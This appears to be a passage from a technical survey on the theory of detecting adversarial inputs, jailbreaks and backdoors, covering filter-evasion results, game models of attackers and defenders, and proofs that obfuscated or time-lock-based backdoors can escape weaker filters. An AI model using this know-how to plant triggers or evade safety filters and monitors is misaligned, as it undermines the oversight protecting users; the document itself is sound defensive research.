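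This example illustrates a general theorem, which Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog first proved under stronger assumptions:

lowest adversarial risk = highest Bayes error the attacker can create by moving each input at most ε

The distributions that achieve the right-hand side are optimal attacks. For such an attack, let η* be the probability that an input is an attack input after the attacker's moves. Cross-entropy is consistent when some optimal attack leaves no inputs with η* exactly 1/2.

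Nobody has a general method for checking this condition. Frank's techniques for finding all the adversarial Bayes classifiers work in one dimension but fail for some distributions in higher dimensions. Nobody has proved that the condition always holds for well-behaved data when ε is small enough. Frank cites a distribution whose ordinary Bayes classifier is unique but for which uniqueness fails for every ε above zero.

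### How fast the adversarial risk falls

Consistency alone does not specify how low the loss must be. In the 2025 paper that contains the counterexample, Frank gives bounds on the excess adversarial risk similar to those for ordinary classification.

In the simplest case, some classifier has zero adversarial risk, for example because the two classes are more than 2ε apart. The lowest adversarial loss is then also zero, so the excess loss equals the total loss and the one-bit rule gives the bound.

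If η* is always at least a distance α from 1/2, the bound is

excess adversarial risk ≤ 2.62 / (φ(0) − H(½ − α)) × excess adversarial loss

where H(η) is the lowest expected loss at an input with attack probability η, and 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. For cross-entropy with α = 0.4, the factor is 7.1, compared with 2.7 for the same gap in ordinary classification. An excess loss of 0.001 nats then limits the excess adversarial risk to 0.7 percentage points.

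However, the gap must exist after the attack. Traffic may contain no borderline inputs until an attacker creates some by moving inputs towards the other class, and Frank points to a distribution where this happens. It is not yet known which properties of the original traffic would prevent it. In one example where the gap survives, η is 1/4 on one interval and 3/4 on another. The attacker cannot cross the space between them, so the best attack is to leave every input unchanged.

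For losses that are consistent on every distribution, α can be zero, and the bound needs no assumption about the traffic. The factor is 5.2 for the ρ-margin loss. Frank quotes a separate result that gives a factor of 1 for the same loss, so the general constant is probably too large.

The last bound covers convex losses whenever the uniqueness condition holds, even if η* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. It depends on how much of the altered traffic has η* near 1/2, and it goes to zero with the excess loss, but very slowly. For the bell curves with means 1.4 standard deviations apart and an attacker with ε = 0.2, the cross-entropy bound based on Frank's estimate of the traffic near 1/2 stays above 100% until the excess loss is below about 7 × 10⁻⁹ nats. The bound explains why adversarial training with cross-entropy can succeed, but it can't certify any real classifier. Frank notes that nobody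 knows whether the bounds are the best possible, or how much data a developer needs to bring the adversarial loss close to its minimum.

### Refusing inputs that look altered

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting that someone has tampered with an input is equivalent to classifying it correctly, apart from a factor of two in the distance and a difference in the amount of computation.

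A detector here is a classifier with a third option, which is to reject the input. It handles an input x robustly at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels everything within ε of x. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects but is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and use the label of that input.

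Suppose x̂ is an altered version of x, at most ε/2 away. The search for an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂ must succeed, because x is one such input. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and so at most ε from x. The detector accepts this input and is robust at that distance, so the input's label is correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

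In the other direction, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects x̂ if the classifier gives a different label to any input within ε/2 of x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, a point halfway between x̂ and x has the same label as x̂, and that label is correct because the classifier is robust at ε/2. Tramèr states this for any measure of distance, but the proof requires a halfway point, which some measures don't guarantee.

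Both constructions are impractical because the search is intractable for a neural network. But they need no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 photographs already produces networks that classify every altered training image correctly, so they don't seem to be limited by computation.

The reduction is therefore a useful check on claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a reported accuracy of 75% against alterations of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best existing classifier achieved 30% at that size. Most of these detectors had probably been tested only against fixed attacks, and researchers later broke several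 of them with attacks designed for the purpose. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly reports that adaptive attacks defeated most of the language model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections that it tested.

The proven robustness results agreed with the theorem. One detector had a proven accuracy of 37% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and a classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% against changes half that size.

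### Why small distances suit text badly

All of these results assume that small changes to an input don't change its correct label, and that the attacker can't make large changes. Neither assumption holds for text. Changing one word turns a question about how to detect a keylogger into a question about how to write one. Translating the second question into French changes every word but not what the sender wants. If distance means the number of words changed, a ball around an attack includes benign prompts and leaves out most of the rewordings an attacker would try. For example, the stories that Gemini 2.5 Pro made out of requests for cyberattacks would lie far from the original requests.

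A measure based on meaning would be more suitable, but nobody knows how to define one that a training algorithm could search exhaustively. The proofs also fail for some natural measures. Tramèr's example is an image patch, measured by the number of adjacent pixels it changes. Two small patches at opposite corners don't combine into one small patch, so this measure violates the triangle inequality, which the reduction relies on. A prompt injection resembles a patch because the attacker inserts a block of text into a document and leaves the rest unchanged.

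### Choosing the whole distribution of attacks

The second model drops the distance limit. Ordinary users send benign inputs with a fixed distribution p₋, and the attacker chooses the distribution of attacks, q. The attacker wants the error rate to be high and the defender wants it to be low. For a given q, the defender's best response is the Bayes classifier, so the attacker looks for

max over q of Σ min(π q(x), (1 − π) p₋(x))

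where the sum runs over all inputs and π is the prevalence of attacks. This is a zero-sum game. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a defender who may flag inputs at random can guarantee the same error rate even by choosing a strategy first.

If nothing restricts q, the attacker can copy the benign distribution exactly. Then η equals π for every input, and no classifier does better than flagging nothing, as long as attacks are the minority. When attacks are rare, flagging nothing is still optimal if the copy is inexact, provided π q(x) never exceeds (1 − π) p₋(x). At a prevalence of 1%, this means that no input is more than 99 times as common among attacks as among benign inputs. The attacker can therefore concentrate on any type of input that makes up at least slightly over 1% of benign traffic.

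In the hypothetical service with 10,000 inputs, 110 of the 9,900 benign inputs (1.1%) are kind B, the ambiguous role-play openings. Suppose the attackers notice that the classifier flags only kind C and rewrite all 100 attacks as kind B.

| Kind | Attacks before | Attacks after | Benign | η after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9,790 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 100 | 110 | 0.476 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | no inputs |

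No kind of input now has η above 1/2, so the Bayes classifier flags nothing and misses every attack. The Bayes error has risen from 0.5% to 1%, the same as with no classifier.

An operator who tracked only cross-entropy would see little sign of the attackers' move. If the operator keeps the classifier that output the true probabilities before the move, its cross-entropy rises only from 0.024 to 0.025 bits, while the share of attacks it misses rises from 50% to 100%. The lowest achievable cross-entropy falls from 0.024 to 0.021 bits, because A and C now each contain only one class and all the uncertainty is in B.

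If a miss instead counts as much as nine false alarms, the threshold on η is 0.1, and the defender's best response to the move is to flag all of B. This blocks 110 benign inputs but catches every attack, for a total loss of 110, compared with 200 before the attackers moved. Crowding into B would therefore be a mistake for the attackers. To escape this defender, they would have to put at most 12 attacks in B and the other 88 in kind A, the ordinary traffic.

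### An attack still has to work

An attacker who sends only ordinary requests gets past the classifier but usually gains nothing harmful. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) makes it a formal requirement that an attacker's inputs both cause errors and be indistinguishable from ordinary ones to beat a defence. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, point out that either condition is typically easy to meet alone. An attacker can avoid detection by forwarding ordinary inputs, and inputs unlike ordinary traffic often cause errors. The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ imposed a similar double requirement, counting an attack only if the model still gave detailed answers.

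The requirement protects the defender least when the harm lies in the sender's purpose rather than in the words. For example, a bomb-maker who sends the neutrally worded question about a pyrotechnic charge imitates a benign user perfectly and gives up nothing by doing so.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model the attacker's trade-off between avoiding detection and doing damage. Sending input x gives the attacker a reward R(x), but detection lowers the attacker's payoff by D and raises the defender's by the same amount. A false alarm lowers the defender's payoff by c. The game has an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, and usually both sides must randomise. The defender flags x with probability d(x).

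For inputs that the attacker uses and the defender sometimes flags, each side must be indifferent between its options:

- R(x) − D × d(x) is the same for all these inputs, or the attacker would send only the best of them. More rewarding inputs therefore face a higher chance of detection.
- π q(x) D = (1 − π) p₋(x) c, or the defender would always or never flag x. The attacks are therefore proportional to benign traffic on these inputs.

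Rearranging the second condition gives η(x) = c/(c + D). This is the threshold that minimizes expected loss in ordinary classification, with D as the loss from a miss. The attacker keeps η(x) at the value where flagging x and letting it through give the defender the same expected loss.

For example, let c = 1 and D = 9 in the 10,000-input service, and let an attack be worth 0 as kind A, 4.5 as kind B and 6 as kind C. At equilibrium, the defender always flags C and flags B half the time, so an attack of kind B earns 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 on average. About 12 of the 100 attacks are of kind B, and the other 88 are harmless messages of kind A. The attackers would all switch to B if the defender never flagged it. They would abandon B if the defender always flagged it, and the classifier would then block 110 innocent users without stopping any attacks.

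Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only classifiers that flag every input whose reward to the attacker exceeds a threshold, and choosing the threshold at random. With 20 possible inputs, the defender then has to consider only 21 classifiers instead of about a million. They contrast these classifiers with logistic regression, whose boundary has a fixed shape regardless of the attacker's rewards.

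The model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even after detection, which limits its use for screening. This assumption fits malware that has already done harm before an app store removes it, but the researchers say that it doesn't fit a spam filter that stops a message before anyone reads it. A classifier that blocks a prompt has the same problem. If a flag also cancelled the reward, the defender would gain D + R(x) from it, so the equilibrium value of η would be lower for more harmful inputs. Random flagging also works only if detection penalizes the attacker, because an attacker who loses nothing when flagged can resend the same prompt until it gets through.

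### When both sides have limited computation

No classifier can detect attack inputs that perfectly imitate benign ones, but one with enough computing power may detect an imperfect imitation. Gluch and colleagues set up a zero-sum game in which the attacker and defender are circuits, with circuit size as the measure of computation. The attacker may send any inputs, however far they are from natural ones. The defender labels each input and may also flag it as suspicious. The defender's payoff is the chance of a correct label, plus the rate at which it flags the attacker's inputs, minus the rate at which it flags natural ones.

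If a small enough circuit can learn the classification task, then for every budget S there is either a single attack of size about S that works against every defender of size well below √S, or a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker of size well below √S, or both.

The proof has two cases, depending on whether the attackers or the defenders win the game between small circuits. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes only a few circuits, so one larger circuit can carry it out. If the attackers win, their mixture is the universal attack. If the defenders win, the defence combines their mixture with an ordinary trained classifier. It tosses a secret coin to decide whether to flag an input when the mixture would flag it or when the mixture and the trained classifier disagree about its label.

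Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply to this game. It relies on a distance limit and an unlimited search, and it requires the detector to judge each altered input correctly. Here, the defender only has to flag attacks at a different rate from natural inputs.

The guarantees are also weaker than they sound. With one choice of constants, the universal attack makes every small defender err on at least 10% of its inputs, while changing the flag rate by at most 1 percentage point. The alternative is a defence that errs on at most 25% of any small attacker's inputs, unless it flags them at a rate at least 0.005 percentage points away from the natural one. An operator would need very many inputs from the same attacker to notice a difference that small.

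## Triggers that no efficient classifier can recognise

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, however long it takes to run, but a screening service has to decide within seconds. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, the lowest error rate achievable in that time can be far above the Bayes error. Some triggers are almost perfectly separable from benign inputs in principle, yet no classifier that anyone could run would do noticeably better than random guessing.

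### Random and pseudorandom strings

Suppose every benign input is a random 256-bit string. Every trigger comes from a pseudorandom generator, a public program that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string. The two classes are equally common.

The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, and the best classifier flags exactly those. It catches every trigger, and it flags a benign input with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Half of all inputs are benign, so

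Bayes error ≤ ½ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹²⁹

The conditional entropy is also practically zero, at most about 2⁻¹²² bits.

To apply this rule, a classifier has to determine whether any seed produces the input string. Trying every seed at 10¹⁸ per second would take about ten trillion years. A classifier that can try only 2⁶⁰ seeds has an error rate of about ½ − 2⁻⁶⁹.

A generator is secure if no efficient program can tell its strings from truly random ones much better than by guessing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the standard definition, which compares how often a program outputs 1 on each kind of string. For every polynomial-time program, the gap must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in the seed length. The two kinds of string are then called computationally indistinguishable.

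Let Δ be the largest gap that any efficient classifier achieves between the share of triggers it flags and the share of benign inputs it flags. For unlimited classifiers, this gap is the total variation distance, and the same formula for the error applies:

error rate ≥ ½ (1 − Δ)

Cross-entropy has a similar limit:

cross-entropy ≥ (1 − Δ) ln 2

To see why, let q be the reported probability that an input is a trigger, and cap the loss on triggers at 2 ln 2, which can only lower the average loss. If benign inputs replaced the triggers, the capped loss −ln q and the benign loss −ln(1 − q) would sum to at least 2 ln 2 at every input, so the average loss would be at least ln 2. A rule that flags inputs when q is above some threshold is itself an efficient classifier, so this replacement changes the average capped loss on triggers by at most 2Δ ln 2. Triggers make up half the inputs, so the average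 loss with the real triggers is at least ln 2 − Δ ln 2.

If Δ is one in a million, every efficient classifier has an error rate of at least 49.99995% and a cross-entropy of at least 0.999999 bits. A developer would see the same results if the two classes were identical. When triggers are rare, an efficient classifier can do almost no better than flagging nothing.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines a version of entropy that takes computation into account. Its conditional form is the expected loss of the program with the lowest total of length and loss among those that run within a time limit. In the example, this conditional form is about one bit per label, although the ordinary conditional entropy is almost zero.

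All of this assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

### Filters weaker than the model they protect

An attacker can use a trigger only if the model reacts to it. In the example, an efficient model could not recognise the trigger either, unless it had something the classifier lacked, such as more time or a secret key.

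Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter can fail to recognise attack prompts just because it has less time than the model it protects. For any program that writes sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a second program, about as fast as the first, whose prompts can make that model produce harmful outputs. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart. The Bayes error can still be tiny, because a classifier with as much time as the model could run the model and check its output.

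The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but take a chosen number of sequential steps to solve, so extra processors don't help. Ball and colleagues also give versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, it is enough to assume that one-way functions exist, and the result covers every polynomial-time filter, including those slower than the model. If the model has a public key, the same conclusion holds if public-key encryption exists.

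These assumptions can fail. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms. The original time-lock puzzle relies on numbers like those used in RSA encryption, while more recent ones rely on the learning-with-errors problem, a candidate basis for post-quantum cryptography. The theorem holds as long as one secure puzzle exists, so breaking one puzzle would not refute it.

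"Significantly faster" is a demanding condition. It usually means taking tᶜ steps instead of t, for some c between 0 and 1. If c were ½ and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would rule out only filters that take fewer than about a million. The gap between Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers and the model they protect is much smaller. The theorem also might not apply to a filter with few parameters if it could run for as long as the model does.

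The theorem shows that a vulnerable model exists, not that any model in use is vulnerable, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), still concludes that resources for safety must at least match those for capability. It argues that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model. This is reasonable for regulators, but a company that screens its own model needs a filter for only that model.

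A similar result holds for filters that read the model's answers. For any model, there is another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This is true even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, computing the measure of harm may take far longer than the filter is allowed to run. The result therefore concerns answers whose harm is very hard to judge, such as a business plan with hidden consequences. It does not show that filters must miss readable instructions for making a weapon.

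The input filter in these theorems also has no access to the model's activations. A probe reads these activations, which may reveal a hidden instruction if the model decodes it. In the cipher experiments by He and colleagues, probes began to work once the model had learned to read the cipher.

### A game in which the defender sees the whole model

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has a complete description of the model. They treat the model as a function that answers 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class F. The game has four steps:

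1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, and has to decide which.

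The defender can also draw random inputs and see the given function's outputs on them. By guessing, the defender wins half the time. The class F is defendable if the defender has a method that wins with high probability whatever the attacker does.

Detecting a backdoor without a particular input to check can be infeasible, so the defender is given one. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cites earlier work in which no efficient test could tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the model. At run time, the defender only has to decide whether the current input is a trigger.

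The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must not see it before choosing f. Suppose F contains the functions that return 1 on exactly one string. An attacker who saw x* first could choose f to return 1 at x* and f* to return 1 at some other random string. Whether the defender received f or f*, the function would return 1 on a random string unrelated to the random input, so no method could do better than guessing.

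### Detection with unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited time, the answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F. This is the largest number d of inputs to which the functions in F can assign every possible combination of labels. For linear classifiers with 4,096 features and an adjustable constant, d is 4,097. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of winning is

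max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means dε up to constant factors. Reliable detection is therefore possible exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender's method is to predict what the original function would have answered:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the given function. With probability at least 4/5, the sample contains no input on which f and f* differ.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the answer at the suspicious input from this sample alone.
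3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Flag the input if the vote disagrees with the given function's actual answer.

With enough votes, the chance of losing is at most about 15dε. For the linear class, this bound is about 6% if ε is one in a million and 0.6% if ε is one in ten million. The Alignment Research Center notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With d equal to a billion, the bound guarantees a 99% chance of winning only if ε is below about 7 × 10⁻¹³.

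If ε is at least about 1/d, the attacker can take d inputs that F can label in every possible way, label them at random, and then change one label. The new labelling is as plausible as the original, so the defender can't tell that anything has changed.

This defence relies on the trigger being random, because fresh random samples then rarely contain it. A real attacker chooses a trigger phrase deliberately, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

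### Detection in polynomial time

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call F efficiently defendable if, for some polynomial p, a polynomial-time method wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), where n is the input length and δ is the allowed failure rate.

A function class F is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in F to any desired accuracy, with high probability, from random labelled examples. Using such an algorithm in the voting method makes the whole defence efficient.

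A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if no efficient algorithm can learn it, at least if programs may consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues describe such a class, made of random-looking functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. An attacker who wants to replace a function f with a backdoored function f* can't find one in the class that is close enough to f. They also extend the class by letting each function have one exceptional input. The attacker can then find a valid f*, but the defender can read the function's description and check whether the given input is the exception.

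Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to run the tree once and flag the input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

For example, suppose f and f* are trees with at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the probability that it reaches depth 20 or more is below 0.1%. If x* reaches depth j in f and depth k in f*, the two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least 2^(−j−k) of all inputs. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, j + k must be at least 40. Since j is almost always below 20, k is almost always above 20. A defender who flags inputs that reach depth 20 or more in f* therefore has false positive and false negative rates below 0.1%.

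Christiano and colleagues call such methods mechanistic, because they rely on how a function computes its answer instead of learning what the answer should be. Probes are used for a similar purpose, but no comparable theorem covers them.

### When seeing the whole model is not enough

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that no efficient program can tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour was the original. The attacker can then change f at the trigger alone, and every polynomial-time defender wins with probability only negligibly above one half.

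As with the pseudorandom strings, the only obstacle is computational. The VC dimension of this class is polynomial in the input length n, while ε is 2⁻ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time.

Access to weights and activations doesn't overcome this obstacle, because the defender already has the full circuit. Information about how the attacker made the circuit could help, since, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a defender with the secret key used in the construction could easily detect the trigger. They think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce such a circuit, although trained networks are hard to interpret in a looser sense. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes existing backdoors based on obfuscation as far from practical, but proves by other means that for a restricted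 class of networks, a backdoor can be undetectable even to a defender with the full weights.

The negative result also assumes that the attacker can choose the function directly, but many attackers can only poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that hard-to-learn triggers are useless to these attackers. If the rule that defines the triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, training must learn that rule for the backdoor to work, so an attacker can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. If training does learn the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could recover it by running the same training.

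However, the defender's examples must come from the same distribution as the attacker's and must include triggers. A defender who has never seen a trigger has no such sample, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't provide a way to get one.

### When the defender does not know what a trigger looks like

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, show that even a defender with unlimited computation can fail for lack of knowledge. In their setting, a model's N training examples either all come from a clean distribution P₀, or each comes from a backdoor distribution P_b with probability γ. The detector must determine which. In the hardest version, it has only the trained model and some clean examples.

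The main theorem gives the detector the whole training set and exact knowledge of P₀. The detector must work for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. If β is above zero and there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 50%. If the number of possible examples is finite, the required N grows roughly as the square root of that number.

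For an error rate of 10% and β = 0.001, the training set would need at least 10⁹ examples for a common table of census records and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. By the same formula, 256-bit strings would require about 10³⁷. A detector can succeed when there are very few possible examples. With three kinds of example and γ = 1%, the paper's positive result guarantees an error rate of 10% from about 185,000 training examples.

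The same argument applies to deciding whether a single input is a trigger. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no detector can guarantee an error rate below the smaller of two probabilities: that the training data and the input are both clean, and that the training data are poisoned and the input is a trigger. If the second probability is the smaller one, at 1%, a detector can reach that limit by flagging nothing.

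This is compatible with the positive theorem of Christiano and colleagues, which assumes a known class of functions with limited VC dimension and a backdoor that changes few answers. Pichler and colleagues allow almost any pair of distributions, so clean examples give little information about what a trigger might look like.

Pichler and colleagues prove that for each detector, some pair of distributions defeats it. The pair can differ between detectors, so the theorem does not show that any single backdoor escapes every detector. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases, and they recommend that designers state their assumptions about the data or the attacker. They also observe that almost all published defences report results only for backdoored models, which leaves out false alarms on clean ones.
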